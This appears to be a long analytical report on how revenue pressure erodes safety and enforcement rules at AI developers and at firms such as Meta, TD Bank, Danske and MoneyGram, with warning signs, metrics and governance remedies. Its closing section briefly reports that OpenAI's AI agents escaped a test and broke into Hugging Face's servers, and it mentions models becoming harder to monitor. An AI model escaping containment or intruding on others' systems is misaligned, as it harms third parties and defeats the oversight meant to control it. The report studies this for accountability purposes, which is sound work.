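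Anthropic kept its rule here, but how much that cost is less clear. The contract was small for a company whose revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The designation probably cost much more than losing the contract. Anthropic puts the lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but it was suing at the time and had a reason to emphasise its losses. It also gained some customers. CNBC reported that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order.

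A June 2026 presidential memo will make such rules harder for any developer to enforce. It bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. A developer that caught a military customer breaking its usage policy would therefore need the government's permission to cut off access, which is the penalty it relies on with other customers.

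### The customers Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had long refused to offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this loophole by barring any company more than half owned by businesses based in China or another country where Claude isn't offered.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million. Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%. That would be a large sacrifice for a rule that no law required, but both estimates of the loss come from the company and nobody outside it has checked them.

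Anthropic had more than one reason for its ban on Chinese firms. The company argued that these firms could be forced to share data with their government or help its armed forces. It also said they could use Claude's answers to train competing models, so the ban protected Anthropic's business too.

The ban didn't keep everyone out. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but it had an obvious interest in finding these accounts, so the case is weak evidence of how hard it looks for violators who don't threaten its business.

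### Rules that Anthropic loosened openly

Anthropic has loosened its usage policy on politics, which once banned all lobbying and campaign content. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said users had found that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the policy banned only deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters and campaigns.

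The second step came in November 2026, when, according to Rijo, Anthropic deleted the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign can now use Claude to help decide which voters get which message, as long as it follows the rest of the policy. Anthropic also gathered its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into a new section on deception, which covers commercial campaigns as well as political ones.

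There is a reasonable case for this, since campaigns have sent different messages to different voters for decades and the harm may come from the deception. But in 2025 Anthropic presented the targeting ban as part of its protection against "misleading or invasive" activity, and a truthful message can still be invasive if it relies on personal data.

Political consultants are an obvious market, and OpenAI still turns them away. No document shows that Anthropic changed the rule to win their business, so the commercial motive is an inference. The new policy took effect nine days after the midterm elections, too late for campaigns to use it in that cycle.

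The same update gave Anthropic more freedom to act against customers. It can now restrict someone's access if it suspects a violation, whereas before it could do so if it learned of one. It can also now respond with a warning. Whether enforcement becomes stricter depends on how Anthropic uses this freedom.

An earlier change involved business customers more directly. Anthropic requires extra safeguards, such as human review, when customers use Claude for sensitive work in areas like law, finance and employment. In 2025 it announced that these requirements apply only when consumers see the results, not when one business serves another. It called this a clarification and gave companies' wider use of Claude as the reason. Anthropic therefore connected a narrower rule with the growth of its most valuable market, though this doesn't prove that revenue drove the decision.

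Anthropic's largest revision was to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the policy in 2023, it promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with a weaker one. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest measures are mostly in the second group. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

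Anthropic's stated reasons were that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments hadn't introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors went ahead.

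That argument has some force, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. Anthropic's original promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became expensive.

The revision was also in Anthropic's financial interest. A pause would have reduced its sales and worried investors, who had put $30 billion into the company earlier that month. Keeping the old promise in writing had also become riskier, because California had begun in January to penalise large developers that break their own frameworks. Anthropic named competition as a reason but not revenue, and Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to the market. A desire to protect revenue is therefore a reasonable inference from the stated concern about competition, but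 it is not documented.

Anthropic made this revision openly and added some new obligations. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of these reports. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that he welcomed the greater openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

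## Which warning signs appear before a scandal does?

Erosion is hard to notice from month to month, but at Meta, TD Bank, Danske and Volkswagen, ordinary records such as budgets, audit reports and meeting notes contained signs of trouble well before the public heard about it.

Some of the clearest warning signs appeared at MoneyGram, an American company that transfers money through shops and other local agents. Scammers persuaded people to send them money, and corrupt agents helped. According to the Department of Justice's *Moneygram International Inc. Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Wire Fraud Violations*, the fraud department began naming suspect agents as early as 2003 and recommended dropping them, but sales executives rarely approved. In April 2007 fraud staff asked to close 32 Canadian outlets that they called "the worst of the worst", but the sales department disagreed and the outlets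 stayed open. Frauds reported by customers in the United States and Canada rose from 1,575 in 2004 to 19,614 in 2008. MoneyGram admitted its part in 2012 and forfeited $100 million.

A 2009 order required MoneyGram to investigate and drop agents with a lot of fraud. According to Electronic Payments International, the Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had acted against small "mom and pop" agents but hadn't dealt adequately with large ones. MoneyGram agreed in 2018 to pay another $125 million.

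### Eight signs and when they appeared

The times in this table run from the earliest clear date for each sign to the date when the main facts became public.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Time before exposure | Who could see it | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A revenue limit on enforcement | Meta, February 2025 | 9 months | Enforcement staff and their managers | A new misuse filter may not reduce paid usage by more than a set percentage |
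| More lenient treatment of large accounts | Meta, 2024 | At least 10 months | Enforcement staff | Large business customers keep access after many more violations than small ones |
| Sales staff consulted before a ban | MoneyGram, 2003; Meta, May 2025 | 6 years to the first order against MoneyGram; 7 months at Meta | Fraud and sales staff, senior executives | An account manager must agree before the safety team suspends a business |
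| Enforcement budget flat while volume grows | TD Bank, from 2018 | 6 years | Compliance staff, executives and, in part, the board | Spending on reviewers and monitoring stays level while requests multiply |
| An unusually profitable customer group | Danske Bank, 2011 | About 5 years | Head office, from the group's own accounts | One reseller or type of customer pays far more than others for no clear reason |
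| Harm that breaks a rule's spirit but not its letter | Meta, autumn 2024 | About 1 year | Policy staff, and the police who reported the scams | Reviewers close many complaints as harmful but allowed |
| Good results only where outsiders look | Volkswagen, 2009; Meta, 2024 | 6 years at Volkswagen; at least 1 year at Meta | Engineers or enforcement staff, and their managers | A model refuses well-known test questions but answers reworded ones |
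| Repeated audit findings left open | TD Bank, 2020, repeating a finding from 2013 | 4 years after the repeat | Internal auditors, boards and the regulator | Testers report the same weakness in one model after another |

Meta's times are minimums because they start from the dates of documents, and the practices may have begun earlier. MoneyGram's customers were losing money throughout, so the long times at the banks don't mean that anyone there had years of calm to act.

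Some of these signs look strong or weak depending on the measure used. Danske's Estonian branch produced about 11% of the group's pre-tax profit in 2011, but only about 2% of its profit before loan losses in 2013, according to the Danish financial regulator's review, *Danske Bank’s management and governance in relation to the AML case* (2018). Two per cent is still four times the branch's share of the group's assets, but an executive could easily overlook it. The figures inside the branch were harder to miss. Russians made up 8% of its customers in 2012 and generated 35% of its profit, so the average Russian customer was about six times as profitable as the average other customer.

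One of the two banks that handled dollar payments for Danske's branch stopped working with it in July 2013 because of concerns about its non-resident customers, and Danske found a replacement. When a business partner gives up income to avoid a company's customers, the company has a good reason to examine those customers. An AI developer could treat the loss of a cloud or payment provider in the same way.

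A closed audit finding can also mislead. Estonia's regulator criticised the branch in 2007 but, according to the Danish FSA, found in a second inspection in 2009 that it had followed up appropriately. When the Estonian regulator became concerned again in 2012, two senior Danske managers replied that they were very aware of the risks and that the branch's processes took account of them. Two years later, Danske's own auditors found that those processes had failed.

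### How often do sound companies show the same signs?

All these companies ended in scandal, or at least in damaging exposure, so their records can show that a sign often comes first. Judging whether a company with the sign is probably heading for a scandal also requires knowing how many sound companies have it.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies are letting revenue erode their safety rules. A warning sign appears at 16 of those 20 and at 294 (30%) of the other 980. Only 16 of the 310 companies with the sign, about 5%, have the problem. That is more than double the 2% rate among all 1,000 companies, but about 19 of every 20 alarms are still false.

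Nobody seems to have counted how many sound companies show the eight signs in the table, but several of the signs are probably common among them. A well-run company may hold its compliance budget flat after buying better software, or ask an account manager whether a customer's strange activity has an innocent explanation. It may also limit how much revenue a new filter can cost it, so that a faulty filter can't block thousands of honest customers overnight.

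Comparing the two groups of companies would be difficult even with a count. Investigators search a disgraced company's records much more thoroughly than anyone searches a sound company's, so they find more signs there. But some companies that appear sound are breaking their rules and haven't been caught, which would make a useful sign look less useful than it is.

Researchers who predict accounting fraud have better data and still get many false alarms. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) compared seven prediction models and found that even the best ones flagged more than 100 honest firms for every fraudulent one. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, illustrates the problem with 10,000 listed firms, of which about 60 are committing fraud. The newer models would catch 42 of the 60 but also flag 3,976 honest firms. A flagged firm would have about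 a 1% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 0.6% for a firm chosen at random.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a flagged firm. Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven models were too expensive for auditors, who would have to investigate every alarm. Several were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations and whose suspicions do relatively little harm to an honest firm. Two older models, one of which Beneish had devised, offered investors the best value. His stake in that result is a reason for some caution, although the study also found his model too expensive for auditors.

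Predictions can be more useful when companies have to disclose the right information. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) used forms that investment firms must file with the American securities regulator. The disclosures that helped predict fraud covered past violations, conflicts of interest, and who monitors the firm. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and more than 40% of the money lost. Fraud was nearly six times as common among those firms as among all firms, although 71% of the cases were at other firms.

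Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that such disclosures significantly predict both fraud by rogue employees and fraud by a whole firm, but predict fraud by rogue employees better. The erosion of safety rules by revenue is closer to firm-wide fraud, the harder kind to predict, because it usually involves managers and budgets as well as individual wrongdoers.

Employees may notice a problem before it leads to a violation that a regulator could record. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) collected anonymous employee reviews from Glassdoor, a website for rating employers. They identified words that were more common in reviews of companies that later committed violations than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined these words into a risk score and tested it on data they hadn't used to build it.

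The score helped predict violations even after Campbell and Shang controlled for a company's size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. It was most useful for predicting problems further ahead, particularly at companies with little history of misconduct. That could make it suitable for AI developers, which are mostly young companies. But it could still flag many innocent companies, even if it improves on other predictions.

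Zhou and Makridis, in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, used Glassdoor ratings from 2008 to 2016. A company's average rating fell by 0.20 standard deviations in years when it was committing financial misconduct that the public didn't yet know about. If ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Plenty of honest companies have a year like that, so the size of the fall is less informative than who became unhappy. The fall was concentrated among older employees, people working in the headquarters' state and those more likely to be managers, who were presumably in the best position to know about the misconduct.

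All of these studies use large numbers of companies, and there are too few large AI developers to train a similar model on. The small number also makes false alarms less of a problem. A sign that is much too weak to support an accusation can still justify a question, and a regulator with a dozen firms can ask all of them the same questions instead of guessing which to examine, as a regulator with 10,000 must.

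Several signs together are stronger evidence than one. In the example of 1,000 companies, a company with two signs of equal strength would have about a 13% chance of having the problem, and one with three would have about a 28% chance. This assumes the signs occur independently, which they often don't. A flat budget can produce a backlog and leave audit findings open, so all three may reflect a single budget decision.

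The best follow-up questions would get different answers from a sound company and one whose safety rules are eroding. If sales staff comment on proposed bans, how often do they get their way? MoneyGram regularly sided with its sales department, whereas a company that was only gathering information would go ahead with most of the bans. If a budget is flat, are cases taking longer to review? If a filter has a revenue limit, does the limit expire once staff have checked that the filter works?

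Cleaning up only the results that outsiders check is harder to explain innocently than the more common warning signs, particularly when staff have written down that this is the purpose. One clear instance should therefore probably count for more than several of the common signs.

### Four measures

A company can also measure some of the signs and compare the results with its own figures from earlier years. This shows whether the signs are getting worse, though false alarms are still possible.

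The first measure is the share of income that comes from violations:

*violating revenue share* = revenue from activity that breaks the company's rules ÷ total revenue

Meta's staff projected that prohibited ads would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. An AI developer could estimate its share of revenue from prohibited uses by choosing 2,000 dollars of revenue at random and having reviewers examine what each dollar paid for. If 30 of the 2,000 had paid for prohibited uses, the estimate would be 1.5%, and the true share would probably be between about 1% and 2%. Unlike a total of what banned customers had paid, a random sample can include violators the company hasn't caught.

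Unequal treatment of customers needs a ratio:

*leniency ratio* = breaches tolerated before suspension for large accounts ÷ breaches tolerated before suspension for typical accounts

Some large accounts at Meta could collect more than 500 strikes, while a small advertiser could collect only eight, a ratio above 62. But this ratio doesn't account for how many adverts each advertiser runs. If the small advertiser ran 1,000 adverts and the large one ran 100,000, eight strikes would be 0.8% of the small advertiser's adverts and 500 would be 0.5% of the large one's, so the large advertiser would face the stricter limit. A company should therefore also calculate the ratio using breaches per thousand adverts or requests.

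Coverage measures how much of the activity anyone or anything checks:

*coverage* = monitored volume ÷ total volume

TD Bank monitored 8% of its transactions by number and 26% by value. An AI developer could likewise measure its coverage by requests, accounts or revenue, and should use the same measure every year. When MoneyGram extended its settlement, it had to agree to include all transfers from the United States in its anti-fraud monitoring, according to the Department of Justice.

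The last measure compares the growth of the business with the growth of the staff and systems that check it:

*capacity gap* = growth in usage − growth in review capacity

Both figures are percentages over the same period, so the gap is in percentage points. Capacity should mean the number of cases a company can review properly in a year. Counting employees instead would penalise a company for buying better software, and would miss a decline in the quality of the work. A gap in one year may be harmless if the company had spare capacity, but gaps accumulate. If usage doubles every year and capacity grows by 50%, each unit of capacity has to cover more than three times as much usage after four years.

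### An invented AI developer

The figures below are invented. They describe a developer that sells subscriptions to individuals and access to its models to businesses.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Violating revenue found by monitoring | $18 million | $24 million |
| Total requests | 100 billion | 250 billion |
| Monitored requests | 90 billion | 150 billion |
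| Cases the company can review properly | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Breaches before suspension, large accounts | 10 | 10 |
| Breaches before suspension, typical accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Accounts banned | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| *Violating revenue share* | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| *Leniency ratio* | 2 | 2 |
| *Coverage* | 90% | 60% |
| *Capacity gap* | not applicable | 130 points |

The company publishes only the total number of bans, which has tripled. The increase came entirely from bans of free accounts that spammers created automatically, which rose from 50,000 in the first year to 700,000 in the second. Bans of all other accounts fell from 250,000 to 200,000, even though the number of requests rose by 150%. A reader who sees only the total would probably conclude that the company has become stricter.

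Coverage fell because the company signed contracts with large businesses that did not want their requests monitored. Unmonitored requests rose from 10 billion to 100 billion. The company may have had good reasons for this, such as protecting medical records, but it now doesn't know what its models do in 40% of requests.

The fall in coverage also makes the violating revenue share look better. If every request brings in the same revenue within a given year, monitored requests earned $1.8 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in the second. Violations accounted for 1% of that revenue in both years, so customers were breaking the rules just as often. The reported share fell by a third only because the company monitored a smaller share of requests in the second year but still divided the violating revenue it found by its total revenue.

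If 2% of the revenue from unmonitored requests came from violations, total revenue from violations would have been $22 million in the first year and $56 million in the second. Their true share of revenue would have risen from 1.1% to 1.4% while the reported share fell.

Lower coverage also hides the shortage of reviewers. Suppose the monitoring software produces five alerts for every million requests it checks. It produced 450,000 alerts in the first year, which the company could handle, and 750,000 in the second, which was 150,000 too many. If the company had kept its coverage at 90%, it would have had 1,125,000 alerts in the second year, nearly twice its capacity.

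In 2023, TD Bank tested a new monitoring system that would have covered far more payments than its old one. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the work, according to FinCEN.

### How a company could game the measures

A company could lower its violating revenue share by defining violations narrowly. Meta's narrow reading of its rules, for example, would have excluded most of the scams that Singapore's police reported. In April 2025 Meta's staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam adverts from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that "current policies would not flag this account", according to the Reuters articles in the Pulitzer Prizes collection. Meta said it removed the adverts for other reasons. A company could guard against this by also having reviewers count the harmful items in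 the sample, whether or not a rule covered them.

The leniency ratio depends on what staff record as a breach. They could send a large customer "advice" where a small one would get a warning, or count a week of violations as a single incident. The company could also keep the written limits equal but let managers grant exceptions, so it is safer to calculate the ratio from what happened to accounts. The Federal Trade Commission accused MoneyGram of failing to record complaints about fraud, which would distort any measure based on complaints.

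A company can overstate its coverage by counting every payment or conversation that passes through its monitoring software, even when the software has almost no chance of catching anything. TD Bank counted its Zelle payments as monitored on that basis. Its internal assessments also reported for years, without anyone testing the claim, that the software covered automated clearing house payments, the American system for transfers such as wages and bills. But the software covered only the international ones, and it lacked the codes to monitor 98% of the domestic ones. An AI developer could test its own coverage by sending invented violations through each part of its service and counting as monitored only the parts where the software regularly caught them.

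A company can easily shrink the capacity gap without improving the work. One way is to count badly trained temporary staff as full capacity. TD Bank used contractors to reduce its backlog, and its own employees described some of their work as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". Another way is to reduce alerts until the existing staff can cope. When TD's staff found that monitoring cash withdrawals in every high-risk country would increase the relevant alerts by more than 250%, they recommended updating the list of countries while changing another setting to produce fewer alerts. Some of the excluded alerts may have been useless, but a company can't know that without checking a sample of them.

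Manipulating all four measures at once is harder than manipulating one. In the invented example, reducing coverage improved the violating revenue share, but anyone who saw both figures would have been suspicious. A company that publishes one measure should publish the others too, along with their definitions and any changes to those definitions.

### Who can see the signs

Employees see more of the warning signs than anyone else, but each usually sees only some of them. A reviewer may know that a large customer has received ten warnings without knowing that small customers are allowed only five. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Colleagues praised it, but Reuters checked five accounts from one report and found that two were still running more than six months later.

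A board can ask for any of the four measures but often sees only what managers choose to present. TD's boards did receive some of the signs. From 2016 to 2019, reports to them marked the teams investigating suspicious activity as "red" because of backlogs, and the board of the American parent company learned that understaffing was one cause. According to FinCEN, that board still failed to act in time. FinCEN also found no evidence that anyone had told the boards about the gaps in coverage until late in the period.

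Danske's directors had even less information. Most internal presentations about the Estonian branch contained little or nothing about its non-resident customers, according to Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). Yet the branch's share of all non-resident deposits in Estonian banks rose from 27% in 2007 to 44% by the end of 2013. A director who had asked for this figure could have seen that the branch was taking a growing share of a risky business.

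Bank regulators can demand internal figures, but they may get misleading answers, as they did from both TD and Danske. The public normally sees none of the four measures. Investors could have noticed part of TD's problem, because managers told them on earnings calls that expenses had been "relatively stable" while the bank grew. But most investors would have taken this as good news, and the calls covered the whole group's spending. Meta told investors in regulatory filings that its work against illicit advertising reduced its revenue, but didn't say how much revenue it was willing to lose.

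The clearest public signs at Meta came from outsiders who counted victims and losses. In February 2024 Singapore's police reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. The same year a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the figure for all other social platforms combined. Meta's size explains some of these results, but both figures were public well before Reuters described the company's internal documents. Police could collect such figures because victims usually know where they met the scammer. Victims seldom know that an AI model was involved, so a similar count for AI developers would need information from the developers themselves.

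## Which safeguards inside a company hold when they cost money?

An employee who notices a warning sign can rarely fix the problem alone. Somebody has to pay for more staff, close a profitable account or delay a launch, and that person may have a budget or a sales target to meet.

American prosecutors judge a company's safeguards when they decide whether to charge it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to consider whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors still use this guidance, according to Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says that the department still expects companies to have effective programmes under its 2026 policy. The guidance is based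 on prosecutors' experience rather than experiments, so it is more useful as a list of questions than as proof that a safeguard works.

### Why TD Bank's three lines failed

Many large companies divide risk control among three groups, an arrangement that the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. Business units, such as bank branches, are responsible for the risks they take. Compliance staff set rules for the business units and monitor them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board.

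Suppose each of the three groups catches 80% of the problems that reach it, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 8 problems in 1,000 get past all three. If a budget freeze cuts each group's success rate to 50%, 125 in 1,000 get through. The three groups therefore give much less protection when the same pressure weakens all of them.

Branch staff, compliance staff and internal auditors at TD Bank each noticed part of the problem, but none of them could make the bank spend more. The head of anti-money-laundering work was himself trying to keep the budget flat.

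### Who the enforcement team answers to

MoneyGram's fraud staff couldn't drop corrupt agents when sales executives objected. One remedy is to have the head of enforcement report to the board instead of to an executive responsible for revenue, and to let the enforcement team close an account without commercial approval.

Prosecutors applying the guidance ask whether compliance staff report directly to directors, how often they meet, and whether senior managers attend. They also compare compliance staff's pay and rank with those of other departments, and ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns. The question about deals is probably the hardest to answer with paperwork alone, because stopping a deal costs the company money and redrawing its organisation chart doesn't.

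The best statistical evidence comes from American banks in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, 2012).

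Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about 70 large American banking groups on how strong their risk management was. The score included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives. Groups that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses.

Both studies are correlational. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans, even if the officer made no difference. Risk officers mainly protect a bank from its own losses, whereas an enforcement team often protects people outside the company, so executives have less reason to listen to it.

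A chief executive can undermine a reporting line by controlling the enforcement head's pay and dismissal, or by choosing what the board sees. The board can reduce this risk by deciding pay and dismissal itself and meeting the enforcement head in private. Paying staff partly in shares, as AI developers often do, creates a further difficulty because even a safety team with no sales target gains when the company grows.

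### Would independent staff block too much?

An enforcement team that never has to think about revenue may become too strict. Its managers hear about every scam that gets through but may hear little from the honest customers they turn away. In the earlier model of Meta's ban threshold, a reviewer who faced no penalty for wrong blocks would ban every advertiser with any chance of being a fraud. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which shows that mistaken bans affect many people.

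A company can hold the team responsible for wrongful blocks by counting the customers affected instead of the revenue lost. Suppose a team closes 1,000 accounts, 950 of them fraudulent and 50 honest. A revenue guardrail like Meta's counts the income from all 1,000 accounts against the team. With a limit on wrongful closures, only the 50 honest accounts count, so the team can close as many fraudulent accounts as it finds, provided it stays accurate.

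Someone outside the team has to decide appeals and check a random sample of closures, or the team could hide its errors. Sales staff can explain why a customer's activity is innocent, as long as they can't veto the decision. The board can decide how many wrongful blocks it will accept to prevent one serious harm. Even with these safeguards, a company that enforces its rules carefully will lose some honest business.

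### Budgets that grow with use

TD Bank's flat budget suggests that an enforcement budget should rise with the amount of activity to be checked. Suppose an AI developer's monitoring produces 50,000 alerts a year and one reviewer can properly handle 2,500, so the company needs 20 reviewers. If alerts double, it needs 40, unless better software lets each reviewer handle more.

Prosecutors ask whether a company has ever refused its compliance staff's requests for money, and why. They also compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect risks. An AI developer that sells advanced models but reviews misuse with old software and a few contractors would do badly on that comparison.

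The evidence for linking budgets to usage comes mainly from cases like TD's, and it doesn't show how large the budget should be. Managers can also defeat the rule by reducing the number of alerts, so before anyone cuts the budget, the enforcement team should sample the activity that no longer triggers alerts.

OpenAI's record shows that a spending promise can fail. In July 2023 it promised a research team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise concerned research rather than enforcement, but it had a similar weakness, because OpenAI hadn't published how much the team would get each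 year and outsiders couldn't tell when it was falling behind.

### Thresholds and strike limits

A company under pressure can loosen a threshold a little at a time. It can make this harder by fixing the threshold before launch and requiring a written reason for any change. The record should include who asked for the change, how many harmful and harmless cases it will affect, and the date the old threshold returns unless someone renews the exception. A return date might have helped at TD, where scenarios that staff turned off for adjustment stayed off for about a decade.

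Medicine offers some evidence that fixing a standard in advance changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other changes may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that researchers had previously been able to choose measures that made their results look better. A company that sets a safety threshold after seeing the sales forecast can similarly choose one that suits it.

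A fixed threshold can still fail if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can also keep the threshold but redefine what they count.

Strike limits need the same protection, so that large customers don't get the extra tolerance that Meta gave its own. The company can set the limit as a rate, such as five confirmed breaches per 10,000 requests. Very serious breaches should count individually, because a large customer could otherwise hide one among millions of harmless requests.

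A reseller with thousands of innocent users needs penalties in stages. The developer might first require the reseller to remove the offenders, then restrict new users, and finally cut off the reseller. The prosecutors' guidance includes useful questions here, such as whether the company has used its right to audit the partner and whether it keeps track of partners it has dropped, so that it doesn't hire them again. Good answers would not prove that the company holds every partner to the same limits, because managers could still grant exceptions to valuable partners or fail to record their breaches.

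### Sales targets without violating revenue

When a company's sales forecast counts sales that break its rules, enforcing those rules makes the sales team miss its target. Suppose the team has to sell $100 million and $10 million of its current sales break the rules. If the enforcement team removes those sales, the sales team falls 10% short and may lose its bonus. If the company sets the target at $90 million by counting only permitted sales, removing the other sales doesn't make the team miss it.

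The company can also take back commission on sales that later turn out to break the rules. A salesperson who earns 5% on a $2 million account gets $100,000. If investigators find that 30% of the revenue came from prohibited uses, the salesperson returns $30,000. This gives salespeople less reason to pursue risky customers, but after the sale it also gives them a reason to hope that nobody investigates. Recovering commission therefore works only if the enforcement team can investigate without the salesperson's help or approval.

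Wells Fargo provides indirect support, since misconduct fell after the bank began to lower its sales goals. But that evidence is about the size of the targets and doesn't isolate the effect of excluding improper sales. A company could also get around the rule by defining revenue from violations narrowly.

### Taking back executives' pay

A company can avoid rewarding executives for harm that becomes public years later by holding back part of a bonus until it knows more, or by recovering the money after paying it. Holding it back is easier because the company doesn't have to sue someone who has already spent the money. Prosecutors consider whether a company does either, and whether it enforces its own recovery rules.

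Wells Fargo's board took about $69 million from John Stumpf, its former chief executive, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch division. About $60 million of the total was shares they had not yet fully earned. The board acted only after the 2016 settlement made the scandal public, 12 years after the internal warning about sales goals. TD recovered much less, and the bonuses it took back reduced its criminal fine by only about 0.1%.

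Studies of pay recovery have mostly examined accounting. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, studied companies that chose to adopt recovery rules. After adoption, managers relied less on accounting judgements to raise reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The total amount of manipulation did not change. Companies that chose to adopt the rules may have differed from others in ways that affected the results. Even so, the study suggests that managers may shift to forms of manipulation that the recovery rules don't cover.

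American listing rules require companies to recover some executive pay after correcting their accounts. But the rules would not apply to Meta's income from scam adverts if Meta recorded that income correctly. An AI developer would need its own rule for recovering pay after specified safety failures, such as knowingly leaving a prohibited use in place. Its board would also have to be willing to use the rule against an executive the company wanted to keep.

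### Raising a concern

A reporting system lets employees raise a problem without going through their own manager. At several companies in this history, staff warned people who had a reason to ignore them. Volkswagen's engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who approved the cheating.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies made through one provider's systems. The companies with more reports had fewer legal problems over the next three years. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and settlements worth 20.4% less.

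A high number of reports can therefore be a good sign, because it may mean that employees trust the system. But the study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble. If a board took the result too literally, managers could raise the number by encouraging trivial complaints.

Prosecutors ask whether a company checks that its hotline works by following test reports from start to finish. The test should include a complaint about a senior executive, since the system is most likely to fail on those. Employees also need clear rules on what they may tell outsiders and protection, partly through the law, from punishment for reporting.

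### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

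OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

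The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He describes communicating with METR as his job. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They write that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

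Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking a story to the press about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor.

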